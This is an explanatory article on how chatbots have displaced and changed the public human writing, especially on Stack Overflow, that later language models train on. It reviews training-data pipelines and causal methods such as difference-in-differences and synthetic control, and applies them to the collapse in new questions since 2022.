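# How chatbots change the human writing that future AI models learn from

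## What do language models learn from, and how can a chatbot's effect on it be measured?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of words. The largest part usually comes from the public web, including forum threads, software documentation, news and hobby pages. People wrote most of this text for one another, not to train models. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Since then, many people have asked chatbots questions they would once have asked in public, and many have posted text that a chatbot drafted or polished. Developers keep collecting new training text from the web, so these changes can affect what later models learn.

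To judge how large those changes are, we need to know how a web page becomes training material and how to separate a chatbot's effect from everything else that happened in the same years.

### How web text reaches a model

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a broad corpus. According to *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), this is where a model learns the structure of language and gains broad knowledge about the world. Post-training comes later, uses much less text, and shapes how the model behaves, for example as a helpful assistant. Many developers now add a stage between the two, called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition of it as a phase shorter than pretraining that mixes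 more specialised material, such as code, mathematics and instructions, with some of the general text.

Few developers disclose everything that goes into these stages (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026), so most of the detail comes from a handful of fully open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one of them, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. The pretraining mix had about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from program code. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together made up 0.04%. Midtraining used a further 100 billion tokens, more than half of which the team classes as synthetic, meaning text generated for the purpose. The web's share also shrinks in the later stages of other models. In *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it falls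 from 70% of the planned mix in the first stage of pretraining (6.4 trillion tokens) to about 10% in the last (0.14 trillion). A change in ordinary web writing therefore mostly affects early pretraining.

The non-profit behind Common Crawl has crawled the web since 2007 and publishes a new snapshot every month or two. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, by Common Crawl's own count. A snapshot's date is a poor guide to when people wrote its text. In June 2026 the crawler captured 2.10 billion pages, but only 479 million of the addresses were new to it, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The crawler had visited the rest, a little over three-quarters, before, and those pages may have changed in the past week or not changed for a decade.

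Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, is a much smaller and tidier source. Its largest site is Stack Overflow, which is for programmers. *Large-Scale Analysis of Discussions by CS Educators Across the Stack Exchange Network* (2026) counted 32.2 million questions and 47.7 million answers on the network's 169 English-language sites as of May 2024. The network has long released its posts as a bulk download under a licence that permits reuse. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes turning a thread into a training document that starts with the question, followed by the answer the asker accepted, if any, and then the other answers in order of votes.

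Question-and-answer posts are useful at every stage of training. For pretraining, *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) used 60.5 million posts from Stack Overflow and a sister site. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) lists Stack Exchange among the sources for midtraining. In post-training, developers need human judgments about which of several answers is better, and votes on the posts supply them. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) used more than 10 million question-answer pairs with their upvotes and acceptance marks. If people stop posting on these sites, developers lose a source of both text and human judgments.

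### How a chatbot can change the corpus

Suppose a programmer gets an error message that no existing page explains. In 2015, the programmer would probably have posted a question on Stack Overflow, where strangers would have answered it and voted on the answers. Now the programmer can ask a chatbot in private instead. This is called displacement, because the question, answers and votes never appear in public, and the private exchange belongs to the company that runs the chatbot. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) points out that this company may learn from the exchange, while its competitors lose open data they could have used.

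The programmer may still post questions and write them unaided, but in phrases picked up from months of reading chatbot answers. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) look for this stylistic influence in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They use unscripted podcasts because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into spontaneous talk. The programmer may instead copy the chatbot's answer into the forum, whole or lightly edited, which adds machine-written text to the corpus.

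A rise in the word "delve" on web pages could come from people picking up chatbots' vocabulary or from chatbots writing the text. The two can look the same, and there is no foolproof way to detect machine-written text, according to *FineWeb* (2024), the AI company Hugging Face's account of how it built a large web corpus. The difference matters a good deal for later models, because people who have only picked up some vocabulary still decide what to say. When a chatbot wrote the text, a later model trained on it learns content as well as style from an earlier model.

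One effect can also hide another. If people paste chatbot answers into a forum, the number of posts can stay steady while the amount of human writing falls. Stack Overflow banned such posts within a week of ChatGPT's release, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge that, to the extent that people ignored the ban, a count of posts understates how much human writing ChatGPT displaced.

### What developers keep

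Developers discard most of the web text they collect before training a model. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Filtering by length, repetition, spam, language and similar criteria cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, and the final mix drew on 3.15 billion, about one in eighty of the original documents. When the team found a cluster of near-identical pages, it kept the most recently crawled one. So if a page's owner has lightly reworded it with a chatbot's help, the reworded version is more likely to be kept than the original.

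The team then scored the remaining pages for quality, using a small classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. The good examples included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, so pages that resemble such conversations tend to score higher. The team repeated its highest-scoring pages up to seven times in the mix. Such a filter could in principle favour text that a chatbot wrote. For a subset called FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had the language model Llama 3 rate about half a million pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the ratings. The company discarded everything that scored below 3 out of 5, which removed 92% of the text.

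Other choices delay or hide the effect that changes on the web have on training data. The web pages in Olmo 3's corpus run to the end of 2024, two years into the chatbot era, but its copy of Wikipedia stops in March 2023. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a model from September 2026 that gets about 80% of its training text from the web, through corpora that other teams had already filtered, such as FineWeb-Edu. Kandpal and colleagues cite evidence that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023, so a kind of writing can disappear from a corpus while people still produce it.

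For these reasons, a change measured on a forum or in a web crawl is a change in the text that models may learn from, not necessarily in the models themselves. Most studies that try to isolate a chatbot's effect measure changes in that text.

### Why before and after is not enough

Comparing the web before and after ChatGPT's release can confuse the chatbot's effect with existing trends and seasonal changes. On Stack Overflow, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, weekly posts fell by a third in the six months after the release, from about 60,000 to 40,000. But they had already fallen from roughly 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so some of the later drop would presumably have happened anyway. ChatGPT was also released at the end of November, so the first weeks afterwards include Christmas and New Year, when programmers post less regardless of their tools.

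The comparison lacks the counterfactual, which is the number of posts there would have been without the chatbot's release. Nobody can observe that number, so every method below estimates it from other data.

### Difference-in-differences

Researchers most often measure a chatbot's effect on a forum by finding a similar forum that the chatbot didn't affect and using how that forum changed to estimate what would have happened without the chatbot. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) call this arguably the most popular research design of its kind.

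In an invented example, a programming forum has 100 posts a week before the chatbot's release and 70 after it. A control forum, on a subject the chatbot handles badly, falls from 100 to 90 over the same period. This suggests that forums lost a tenth of their posts for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so the programming forum would have had 90 without it. The chatbot's estimated effect is 0.70/0.90 − 1, or −22%, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would have given −30%.

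This estimate assumes that the chatbot did not affect the control forum. Suppose that some of the control forum's members used the chatbot too, and that without it the control would have stood at 95. Then forums in general lost only 5%, and the true effect on the programming forum is 0.70/0.95 − 1, or −26%. The researcher has subtracted the chatbot's effect on the control forum from its effect on the programming forum. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) derives the general result that the method subtracts any spillover onto the controls. If the spillover runs in the same direction as the main effect, the estimate shrinks towards zero, as *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows for experiments.

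The error can also go the other way. Suppose the programming forum grows so quiet that some of its members move to the control forum and write 5 of its 90 posts. Without the chatbot, the control forum would have had 85 posts, so the true effect is 0.70/0.85 − 1, or about −18%. The estimate of −22% overstates the decline because the researcher has counted people who moved as people who stopped writing, and has also included their posts in the benchmark. Local taxes can cause the same problem. *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) recounts that when Philadelphia taxed sweetened drinks, purchases fell in the city and rose in neighbouring areas. Comparing the city with its suburbs would therefore exaggerate the tax's effect.

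With several forums and many weeks, researchers do the same calculation by regression. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues use the standard form:

$$\log(\text{Posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta \times \text{Treated}_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

Here $p$ stands for a platform and $t$ for a week. The unit effect $\alpha_p$ is a constant for each platform and accounts for some platforms always being busier than others. The time effect $\lambda_t$ is a constant for each week and accounts for anything that affects all platforms together, such as a shared holiday. $\text{Treated}$ equals 1 for the exposed platform in the weeks after the release and 0 otherwise, $\varepsilon_{p,t}$ is leftover noise, and $\beta$ is the effect. Neither set of constants accounts for an event that affects only one platform. For example, the Russian-language Stack Overflow is one of the controls in this study,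 and the invasion of Ukraine is visible in the posting data.

Because the regression uses logarithms, $\beta$ has to be converted to a percentage change with $e^{\beta} - 1$. In the invented example, $\beta$ is log 0.70 − log 0.90 = −0.251, which converts back to −22%. Reading $\beta$ directly as −25% would overstate the fall. This error grows with the size of the effect, but it hardly matters for small coefficients such as the Stack Overflow study's −0.163, which converts to a fall of 15%.

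### Parallel trends and how to probe them

The regression assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the release, the exposed forum and its controls would have changed by the same proportion. They can differ in size, but they must have been following the same trend before the release.

Researchers can use an event study to check whether the trends were parallel before the release, but nobody can check whether they would have stayed parallel without it. An event study replaces the single coefficient $\beta$ with a separate one for every week, and sets the coefficient for the week just before the release to zero as the reference. Each coefficient gives the gap between the exposed forum and the controls in that week, relative to the reference week. If the trends were parallel, the coefficients for the weeks before the release should be close to zero, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy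 Evaluation* (2022) explains. A steady fall from, say, +0.10 a year earlier to zero at the release would mean that the exposed forum was already declining relative to the controls, and that some of its later decline is probably a continuation of that trend. The coefficients after the release show how the effect builds up, which a single average hides when people adopt a tool gradually.

Those early coefficients are a kind of placebo test, as *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) points out, because they measure an "effect" before there was anything to cause one. Researchers also run other placebo tests, such as pretending that the release happened a year earlier or applying the analysis to a forum that the release should not have affected. Yakura and colleagues tried 28 false release dates in their podcast data and found no shift at any of them.

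A clean placebo result offers only limited reassurance. If each weekly coefficient has a margin of error of plus or minus ten percent, the test will miss a real drift of a few percent. Two forums that moved together for five years can also diverge in the sixth, for instance because one changed its moderation rules in the month of the release.

### Synthetic control

Often neither a single forum nor the plain average of several makes a good control. The synthetic control method builds a better one by taking a weighted average of them. The version now in general use comes from work by Alberto Abadie and co-authors. *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods* (Doudchenko and Imbens, 2016) summarises its rules: researchers choose weights for the unaffected units, called donors, so that their weighted average matches the affected unit before the event, with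 no weight below zero and all the weights summing to one.

In the following invented data, a programming forum has two possible donors, A and B, and the chatbot appears between the third and fourth quarters.

| Weekly posts | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 (after release) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming forum | 100 | 96 | 92 | 66 |
| Donor A | 120 | 112 | 104 | 96 |
| Donor B | 40 | 48 | 56 | 64 |
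| Synthetic control (75% A, 25% B) | 100 | 96 | 92 | 88 |

Neither donor works as a control alone, because donor A is shrinking too fast and donor B is growing. A weighted average of 75% A and 25% B matches the programming forum exactly in all three quarters before the release. In the first quarter, for example, it is 0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 40 = 100. The same average is 88 in the fourth quarter, but the forum had 66, so the estimated effect is 66/88 − 1, or −25%.

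With these numbers, ordinary difference-in-differences would have overstated the chatbot's effect. Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, write both methods as one formula in which only the weights differ, and difference-in-differences gives every control the same weight. The equal average of A and B is 80 in all four quarters, so the method attributes the forum's whole fall to the chatbot. The forum fell from its earlier average of 96 to 66, which gives an estimate of −31%. The extra six points come from the decline that was already under way.

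The match is this exact only because the data are invented. The Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool* warns that the affected unit must lie within the range of its donors, since an average can't exceed its largest member. When del Rio-Chanona's team collected their data, Stack Overflow had 58 million posts and the largest control platform, Mathematics Stack Exchange, had 3.5 million, so no average of the controls could reach Stack Overflow's raw counts. A researcher would have to rescale the series first or use the looser version of the method that Doudchenko and Imbens propose, which permits a constant gap between the unit and its synthetic control. Abadie (2020), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, cautions more generally against applying the method mechanically, without regard to the setting.

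To run a placebo test on a synthetic control, the researcher pretends that each donor in turn was the affected unit, builds a synthetic control for it from the other donors, and records how much worse the match becomes after the release. If the real unit's match worsens more than that of any of 99 donors, it ranks first out of 100, which would happen by luck about one time in a hundred. With only two donors, as in the table, the real unit would rank first by luck one time in three. A convincing synthetic control therefore needs many unaffected donors.

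*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2018) combines the two methods. The researcher weights the controls so that their trend before the event runs parallel to the affected unit's, even if their levels differ. The researcher also gives more weight to the periods before the event that are most like the period after it, then calculates a difference-in-differences on the weighted data. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) applies this method to GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers.

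### A worldwide release leaves few controls

Better weights do not help if the chatbot has also affected the donors, and they can even make the bias worse. In the table, suppose the chatbot had cost donor A 8 of its posts in the fourth quarter. Without that loss, the synthetic control would have been 94, and the true effect would be −30% rather than the −25% the researcher reports. The same loss at donor B, which carries a quarter of the weight, would have moved the true figure only to −27%. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) notes that contamination in a heavily weighted donor can bias this method more than difference-in-differences, and that the method may actively select such donors. For example, the forum whose history best matches Stack Overflow's is likely to be another programming forum, whose members have the same chatbot. Yakura's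 team faced the same problem when building a counterfactual for the word "delve". They avoided words of similar meaning, which chatbots might also have spread, and matched words by how often people had used them before the release.

Unlike a medicine trial or a state tax, ChatGPT's release left no obvious control group, because it became available in most countries on the same day and for nearly any subject. Some researchers use places without official access as controls, as Quispe and Grijalba do in comparing 120 countries that had ChatGPT at launch with 27 that did not. Others use subjects that early ChatGPT handled badly, such as advanced mathematics. Economists also used Italy's temporary ban in 2023 to study the effect of losing access, comparing Italy with France and Austria.

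All of these control groups were partly exposed to ChatGPT. People in Russia and China reach it through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, and the use of such tools jumped in Italy during the ban. This exposure probably makes the estimated effect on Stack Overflow too small, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat their estimate as a lower bound. That seems right for their controls, since a programmer who gives up on Stack Overflow has little reason to start posting about research mathematics. It would be less reliable for a study that compared similar programming forums, because users might move from one to another.

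Such comparisons become less reliable over time. The same team had Stack Overflow's post counts up to spring 2024 but ended the causal analysis in May 2023. They explain that capable models spread after that date, including some available in Russia and China, and that chatbots improved at mathematics, so the comparison platforms could no longer show how posting would have changed without chatbots.

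One way around this problem is to forecast the affected forum from its own past instead of using controls. In the table, a forum that loses 4 posts a quarter should reach 88 in the fourth quarter, which matches the synthetic control. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026) show in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* that such forecasts can recover an effect even when every unit is exposed, provided that the old pattern would otherwise have continued. They consider that condition plausible mainly over short periods. A forecast for Stack Overflow at the end of 2026 would have to run four years past the last data from before ChatGPT.

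## Did ChatGPT cause the fall in posting on Stack Overflow?

ChatGPT very probably caused a large part of the fall in posting in the first six months after its release. Two research teams, using different comparisons, both found that Stack Overflow lost activity faster in that period than its earlier decline would explain. The number of new questions has since fallen almost to nothing, but nobody can say as confidently how much of that later fall chatbots caused.

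### A comparison with four other forums

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, whose regression appears above, did the more detailed study. They counted the questions and answers posted each week from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, covering 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 after. They started in 2022 to leave out the surge in posting early in the pandemic and the return to trend in 2021.

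Two of the four control forums are Mathematics Stack Exchange, which takes university-level mathematics questions, and MathOverflow, which takes research-level ones. The free version of ChatGPT at the time scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams, so it was a poor substitute for either. The other two are programming forums, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, whose users had trouble reaching ChatGPT because OpenAI did not offer it in Russia or China.

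Each pair of comparison sites makes up for a weakness in the other. A slump in programming work would reduce posts on Stack Overflow but not on the mathematics sites, so a comparison with those sites alone could overstate ChatGPT's effect. The Russian and Chinese forums share Stack Overflow's subject, but their users were living through different events, including a war. The results held when those two forums were excluded.

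Stack Overflow had an estimated 15% fewer posts, averaged over the 25 weeks, than it would have had without ChatGPT, based on the controls. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 5% to 24% (coefficient −0.163, standard error 0.058).

The fall began slowly, which the average doesn't show. The team also ran an event study, using the last week before the release as the reference. It showed a steady decline beginning about eight weeks after the release. The decline levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023, about when traffic to ChatGPT peaked.

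The 15% figure compares the average week after the release with the average week of 2022, while the 25% figure compares late April with a single week in November.

If ChatGPT reduced weekly posts by 25%, Stack Overflow would have had about 53,000 a week without it at the end of those six months, instead of 40,000. ChatGPT would then account for roughly 13,000 of the 20,000 weekly posts lost, and the other 7,000 would have been lost anyway.

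### Why the team calls 25% a lower bound

The estimated 25% fall may understate ChatGPT's effect, mainly because the control forums were also exposed to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT reduced posting on those forums by 5%, the true effect on Stack Overflow would be 1 − 0.75 × 0.95, or 29%. Pasted ChatGPT answers also lower the estimate because they count as posts. Weekly posts kept falling after the analysis ended, to about 30,000 by May 2024, according to the paper.

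The 25% estimate is a lower bound if we consider only these particular errors. It could still be too high because of sampling error, or if Stack Overflow alone lost users that winter for some unrelated reason.

The team looked for supporting evidence in Stack Overflow's survey of software developers, which drew 89,184 responses in May 2023. They compared ChatGPT users with non-users matched on age, education, experience, employment, industry, country and programming language. The ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points less likely to post at least once a week, a relative difference of 2.7%.

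That is in the right direction but far too small to account for a 15% fall. The team thinks this is because Stack Overflow recruited respondents mostly through its own channels, so people who had already drifted away were less likely to answer. Three-quarters of the respondents had posted on the site, and 42% visited it daily. The survey was also done only once, so it cannot show whether people posted less after they took up ChatGPT or had always posted less, and it adds little to the comparison of forums.

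### One exposed site, already in decline

The regression's 370 data points are repeated measurements of five forums, only one of which counts as exposed. The standard errors allow for shocks common to all the forums in a given month, but not for a lasting shock to Stack Overflow alone. A placebo ranking of the kind described earlier would not help much, because Stack Overflow would rank first among five forums by chance one time in five.

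Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT's release, with weekly posts falling by about 10% a year between 2016 and 2022. The midpoints of the periods before and after the release are about eight months apart, so at that rate the site would have lost around 7% of its posts between them even without a chatbot. If the control forums had been holding steady, nearly half of the 15% fall would just be the earlier trend.

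Two checks suggest that this did not happen. The controls moved much as Stack Overflow did during 2022, and the result held when the team gave each forum its own trend line. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023), the study's first version, reports the estimate with such trends. Its main model uses data from January 2019 on, includes a separate straight-line trend for every forum, and finds a fall of 15.6%, almost the same as the later model without the trends. A steady decline therefore cannot explain the result. A straight line would not account for a decline that was already speeding up in late 2022, though the weekly estimates from before the release should have shown some sign of that.

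The evidence is weaker for questions alone. The preprint's coefficient for questions is −0.112 with a standard error of 0.062, and the published one is −0.105 with a standard error of 0.060. Both are significant only at the 10% level. The published coefficient converts to a 10% fall, but the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 1% rise. Since posts overall fell by 15%, answers must have fallen more than questions. Questions matter most in the long run because every thread starts with one.

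Both versions also describe the drop as "more than five years" of the earlier decline in half a year, but their own numbers do not support this. By their account, weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year, so a loss of 20,000 equals a little under three years of the earlier decline. Measured in percentages, as in the regression, it equals about four years. The 13,000 posts that the estimate attributes to ChatGPT equal just under two years. That is still a sharp break for six months, and the error does not affect the regression.

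### Reddit did not lose its programmers

In the second study, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) counted the daily questions on each of Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023. Their control was the same topics a year earlier, rather than foreign forums and mathematicians. If questions about Python always drop at Christmas, they drop in both years, so the holiday's effect cancels out. They found a marked fall in questions per topic after ChatGPT's release, which del Rio-Chanona's team puts at roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

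This design doesn't depend on how many Russians had ChatGPT or what mathematicians were doing. But it assumes that, without ChatGPT, activity would have changed over the winter of 2022–23 as it had over the winter before, so it counts anything unusual about the second winter as an effect of ChatGPT. Because the two studies have different weak points, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, especially since this one finds a clear fall in questions, where the other's results were least certain. However, an event that affected only Stack Overflow in those months would bias both results.

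Burtch and colleagues also estimated the loss of visitors by comparing Stack Overflow with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of sites drawn from the 1,000 most popular. They used the sites whose traffic best predicted Stack Overflow's between September and November 2022. Compared with this mix, Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12%. Three months is a short period for matching, and it doesn't include Christmas, so the weights could not reflect how much more traffic falls over the holidays on a site for working programmers than on a shopping or news site.

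Other traffic figures from 2023 vary widely. A popular chart showed a loss of about half. *Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?*, an article in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, attributed part of that loss to a change in Google's measuring software and gave a corrected figure of 35%. Engineers at Stack Overflow told the newsletter that their internal data showed no such dramatic drop. Counts of posts are better evidence because they don't depend on how traffic is measured.

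Burtch and colleagues repeated the year-on-year analysis on Reddit forums devoted to the same programming topics and found no detectable decline. A general slump in programming is therefore an unlikely explanation for Stack Overflow's losses, because it should have reduced posting on Reddit too.

The researchers attribute the difference to social ties. Stack Overflow is strictly for questions and answers, and its users have little other contact. Programmers on Reddit also chat and get to know each other, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for that. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes an August 2026 study of seven Stack Exchange sites that fits this explanation. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's release, while committed regulars barely changed.

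But the two sites differ in more than social ties. People go to Reddit's programming forums to share news, show off projects, complain about employers and ask for career advice, and ChatGPT in early 2023 could replace little of that. ChatGPT also gave them something new to discuss. Requests for help on Reddit could have fallen while posts about AI replaced them, and a count of all posts would not show the change. Some people who gave up on Stack Overflow may also have moved to Reddit. To test the social-ties explanation properly, a researcher would have to count only the requests for technical help on Reddit. If those did not fall either, the explanation would be more convincing.

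### From 109,120 questions a month to 969

Both causal studies end in the first half of 2023. Anyone can get later question counts from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a tool for searching the network's database. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site about AI for IT professionals, gives the results of one widely shared search, query 1926661, with data up to 24 October 2026.

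| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

These monthly figures include only questions, so they can't be compared with the weekly posts above, which also include answers. 109,120 questions a month is about 25,000 a week, a little over two-fifths of the 60,000 weekly posts at the time.

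The query also leaves out questions that have since been deleted, so the counts depend on when someone runs it. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives that figure for July 2026, but by late October the query returned only 1,175 for the same month, nearly a fifth fewer. PPC Land also found two figures in circulation for the fall between December 2024 and December 2025, 78% and 81.5%, and the numbers in the table give 77%. Users and moderators have had longer to delete questions from older months, so the true fall since 2022 is probably somewhat steeper than the table shows. Even if nine out of ten questions from September 2026 had already been deleted, people would have asked fewer than 10,000 that month, still 91% below November 2022.

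Almost half of the fall in Stack Overflow's monthly questions came before ChatGPT, but the fall was much steeper afterwards. The site lost about 98,000 monthly questions, or 47%, in the almost nine years from its peak to November 2022. By September 2026, less than four years later, it had lost about 108,000 more, or 99% of what remained.

If the earlier decline had continued, the site would have received between 66,000 and 82,000 questions in September 2026. The lower figure assumes that it kept losing the same number of questions each month, and the higher one assumes the same percentage. This is a crude forecast over almost four years, and it could easily be off by tens of thousands. But the error would have to be far larger for the earlier decline to explain the actual count of 969, so something new caused the collapse after 2022.

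### Why the 2023 estimate does not carry over

Applying the 25% to the later figures would be a mistake. If chatbots were still removing only a quarter of the questions, the site would have had about 1,300 in September 2026 without them, and something else would have to explain nearly all of the fall since 2022. Attributing the whole 99% to ChatGPT would be equally wrong, because it assumes that the site's earlier decline stopped on the day of the release.

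Rerunning the regression on newer data would not give a better estimate, because chatbots can now also answer the kinds of questions asked on the control forums. If they reduced posting on Mathematics Stack Exchange about as much as on Stack Overflow, comparing the two sites would show hardly any effect, even if chatbots caused the entire decline on both.

The technology has also changed since the 2023 estimate, which measures the effect of a chatbot in a browser window, into which a programmer had to paste code. Programmers now also use coding agents, which can read a whole project, run the program and try to fix any errors, so programmers often no longer put the problem into words for anyone. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools in the company's annual surveys rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

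A shrinking forum can also keep shrinking by itself. Many people answer questions partly for recognition, and del Rio-Chanona's team notes that they get less of it when fewer developers see their answers. With fewer people answering, questions take longer to get a reply, which gives people another reason to ask elsewhere. Chatbots may therefore have started a decline that would now continue without them. It would be hard to separate the direct effect of chatbots from this knock-on effect by comparing the site's activity in 2022 and 2026.

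### The site's own part in its decline

Many programmers blame Stack Overflow itself. In an online discussion that KIberblick summarises, former users complained that other members closed questions quickly, marked them as duplicates and were harsh to beginners. Techzine, a technology news site, also reports that the site's policy of focusing on a limited number of "high-quality" questions makes it hard to attract new users. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes competition that predates ChatGPT. Around 2020, developers began joining programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking a question was much more relaxed, and others turned to video.

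These explanations fit the years before 2022 well. They do not explain the break that winter well, because the rules, the tone and the chat groups had all been there for years. Nor do they explain why posting fell most for the widely used programming languages, which had the most code in ChatGPT's training data, since a harsh tone towards beginners should not depend on how much code a language has. Across languages, del Rio-Chanona's team found a correlation of −0.45 between the number of public code projects and the change in the posting trend.

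ChatGPT and Stack Overflow's treatment of people who asked questions probably worked together to reduce posting. People put up with being told that their question was a duplicate as long as the site was the best place to get an answer. A chatbot answers in seconds and never closes a question, so people who had long resented this treatment could now leave. If so, Stack Overflow would have lost fewer people to ChatGPT if it had treated them better. A regression cannot divide the loss between the two causes, because each increased the other's effect.

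### Stack Overflow's reply

Stack Overflow responded to the latest predictions of its demise in a blog post on 29 October 2026, most of which the technology news site Slashdot reproduces in *Stack Overflow* (2026). The senior vice-president for community writes that such predictions "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". Programmers who get an answer from an AI tool may still be relying on something a person once wrote on Stack Overflow, because AI companies train their models on its content. The post adds that, besides running the public site, the company sells a knowledge system for firms and has opened a test version of an exchange where AI agents share and check solutions. The company had made similar points before. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told ITPro in *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* that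 "Stack is far from dead", and Techzine reports the company's view that the number of questions is a poor measure of the site.

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow is close to the right measure of what later models can learn there about new software, because they can learn about it from the site only if people keep writing about it. Developers can still train models on the old answers, which remain online. The number may well be a poor measure of the company's health, since a business can grow while fewer people post on its public forum.

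The reply does not dispute the counts, and it accepts that AI has changed what developers do. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less often for simple questions. That is more direct evidence of displacement than the small difference in the 2023 survey, although it is about visits rather than posts. Developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check answers from AI. Since the site gets fewer than a thousand new questions a month, most of that checking must rely on older posts.

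The survey received 30,903 responses, about a third of the number in 2023 (Stack Overflow, 2026). People who have stopped using the site are the least likely to respond.

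## Which questions and which contributors disappeared?

Easy questions disappeared from Stack Overflow fastest, so the questions that remain are harder on average. But there are also far fewer hard questions than in 2022. On the Stack Exchange sites where chatbots are most useful, newcomers have become much less likely to stay, while studies disagree about whether experienced contributors are leaving faster than before.

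### Grading 54,600 questions

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the longest period of these studies. It uses over two million Stack Overflow questions from the two years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after it. To measure difficulty, the researchers sampled 30 questions a day about Python, the site's most common programming language, and had a language model grade each one as basic, intermediate or advanced.

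Before the release, basic questions averaged 33.5% of the total and intermediate ones 53.3%. By week 156, three years later, basic questions had fallen to 6.7% and intermediate ones to 35.1%, while advanced questions had risen from 15% to 53.8%.

These final shares add up to only 95.6%, although every question should belong to one of the three grades. The paper does not explain the gap. Perhaps the model failed to give some questions a usable grade, or the three figures come from slightly different points on the team's graph. Even if all the missing questions were basic, the basic share would still have fallen to 11%, so the gap is too small to change the result.

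The grading is a bigger worry. Four trained people first graded 324 questions, and all four agreed on only 124. The team checked the model against those 124 clear cases, so it probably does worse on the rest. Random mistakes would not create a trend, but mistakes that grew more common over time could. Questions did get longer, so a model that rated longer questions as harder would show difficulty rising even if it hadn't. A second language model gave similar results, though it may have the same bias.

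Han and colleagues also measured the code's cyclomatic complexity, which requires no judgment. It counts the points where a program can take different paths, such as an "if" or a loop. Across 13 programming languages, the code in people's questions was about 4.9% more complex by week 156 than its earlier trend predicted. This increase is small compared with the more than threefold rise in the share of advanced questions. The two results are compatible, since two lines of code can cause a puzzling crash, but the complexity result only modestly supports the grades.

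### What a break in the trend can show

To find out whether these trends changed when ChatGPT appeared, the team used a Chow test. The researcher first fits one straight line to all 260 weeks of data, then fits separate lines to the weeks before and after the release. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

$$F = \frac{(S_{\text{one}} - S_{\text{two}})/k}{S_{\text{two}}/(n - 2k)}$$

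$S_{\text{one}}$ is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the single line, and $S_{\text{two}}$ is the same sum for the pair of lines. Each line has $k = 2$ parameters, a level and a slope, and $n$ is the number of weeks. If nothing changed, $F$ should be around 1 and would exceed 3 only about one time in twenty. $F$ was 224 for the share of advanced questions, 68 for intermediate and 50 for basic, but 4.1 for the complexity of the code.

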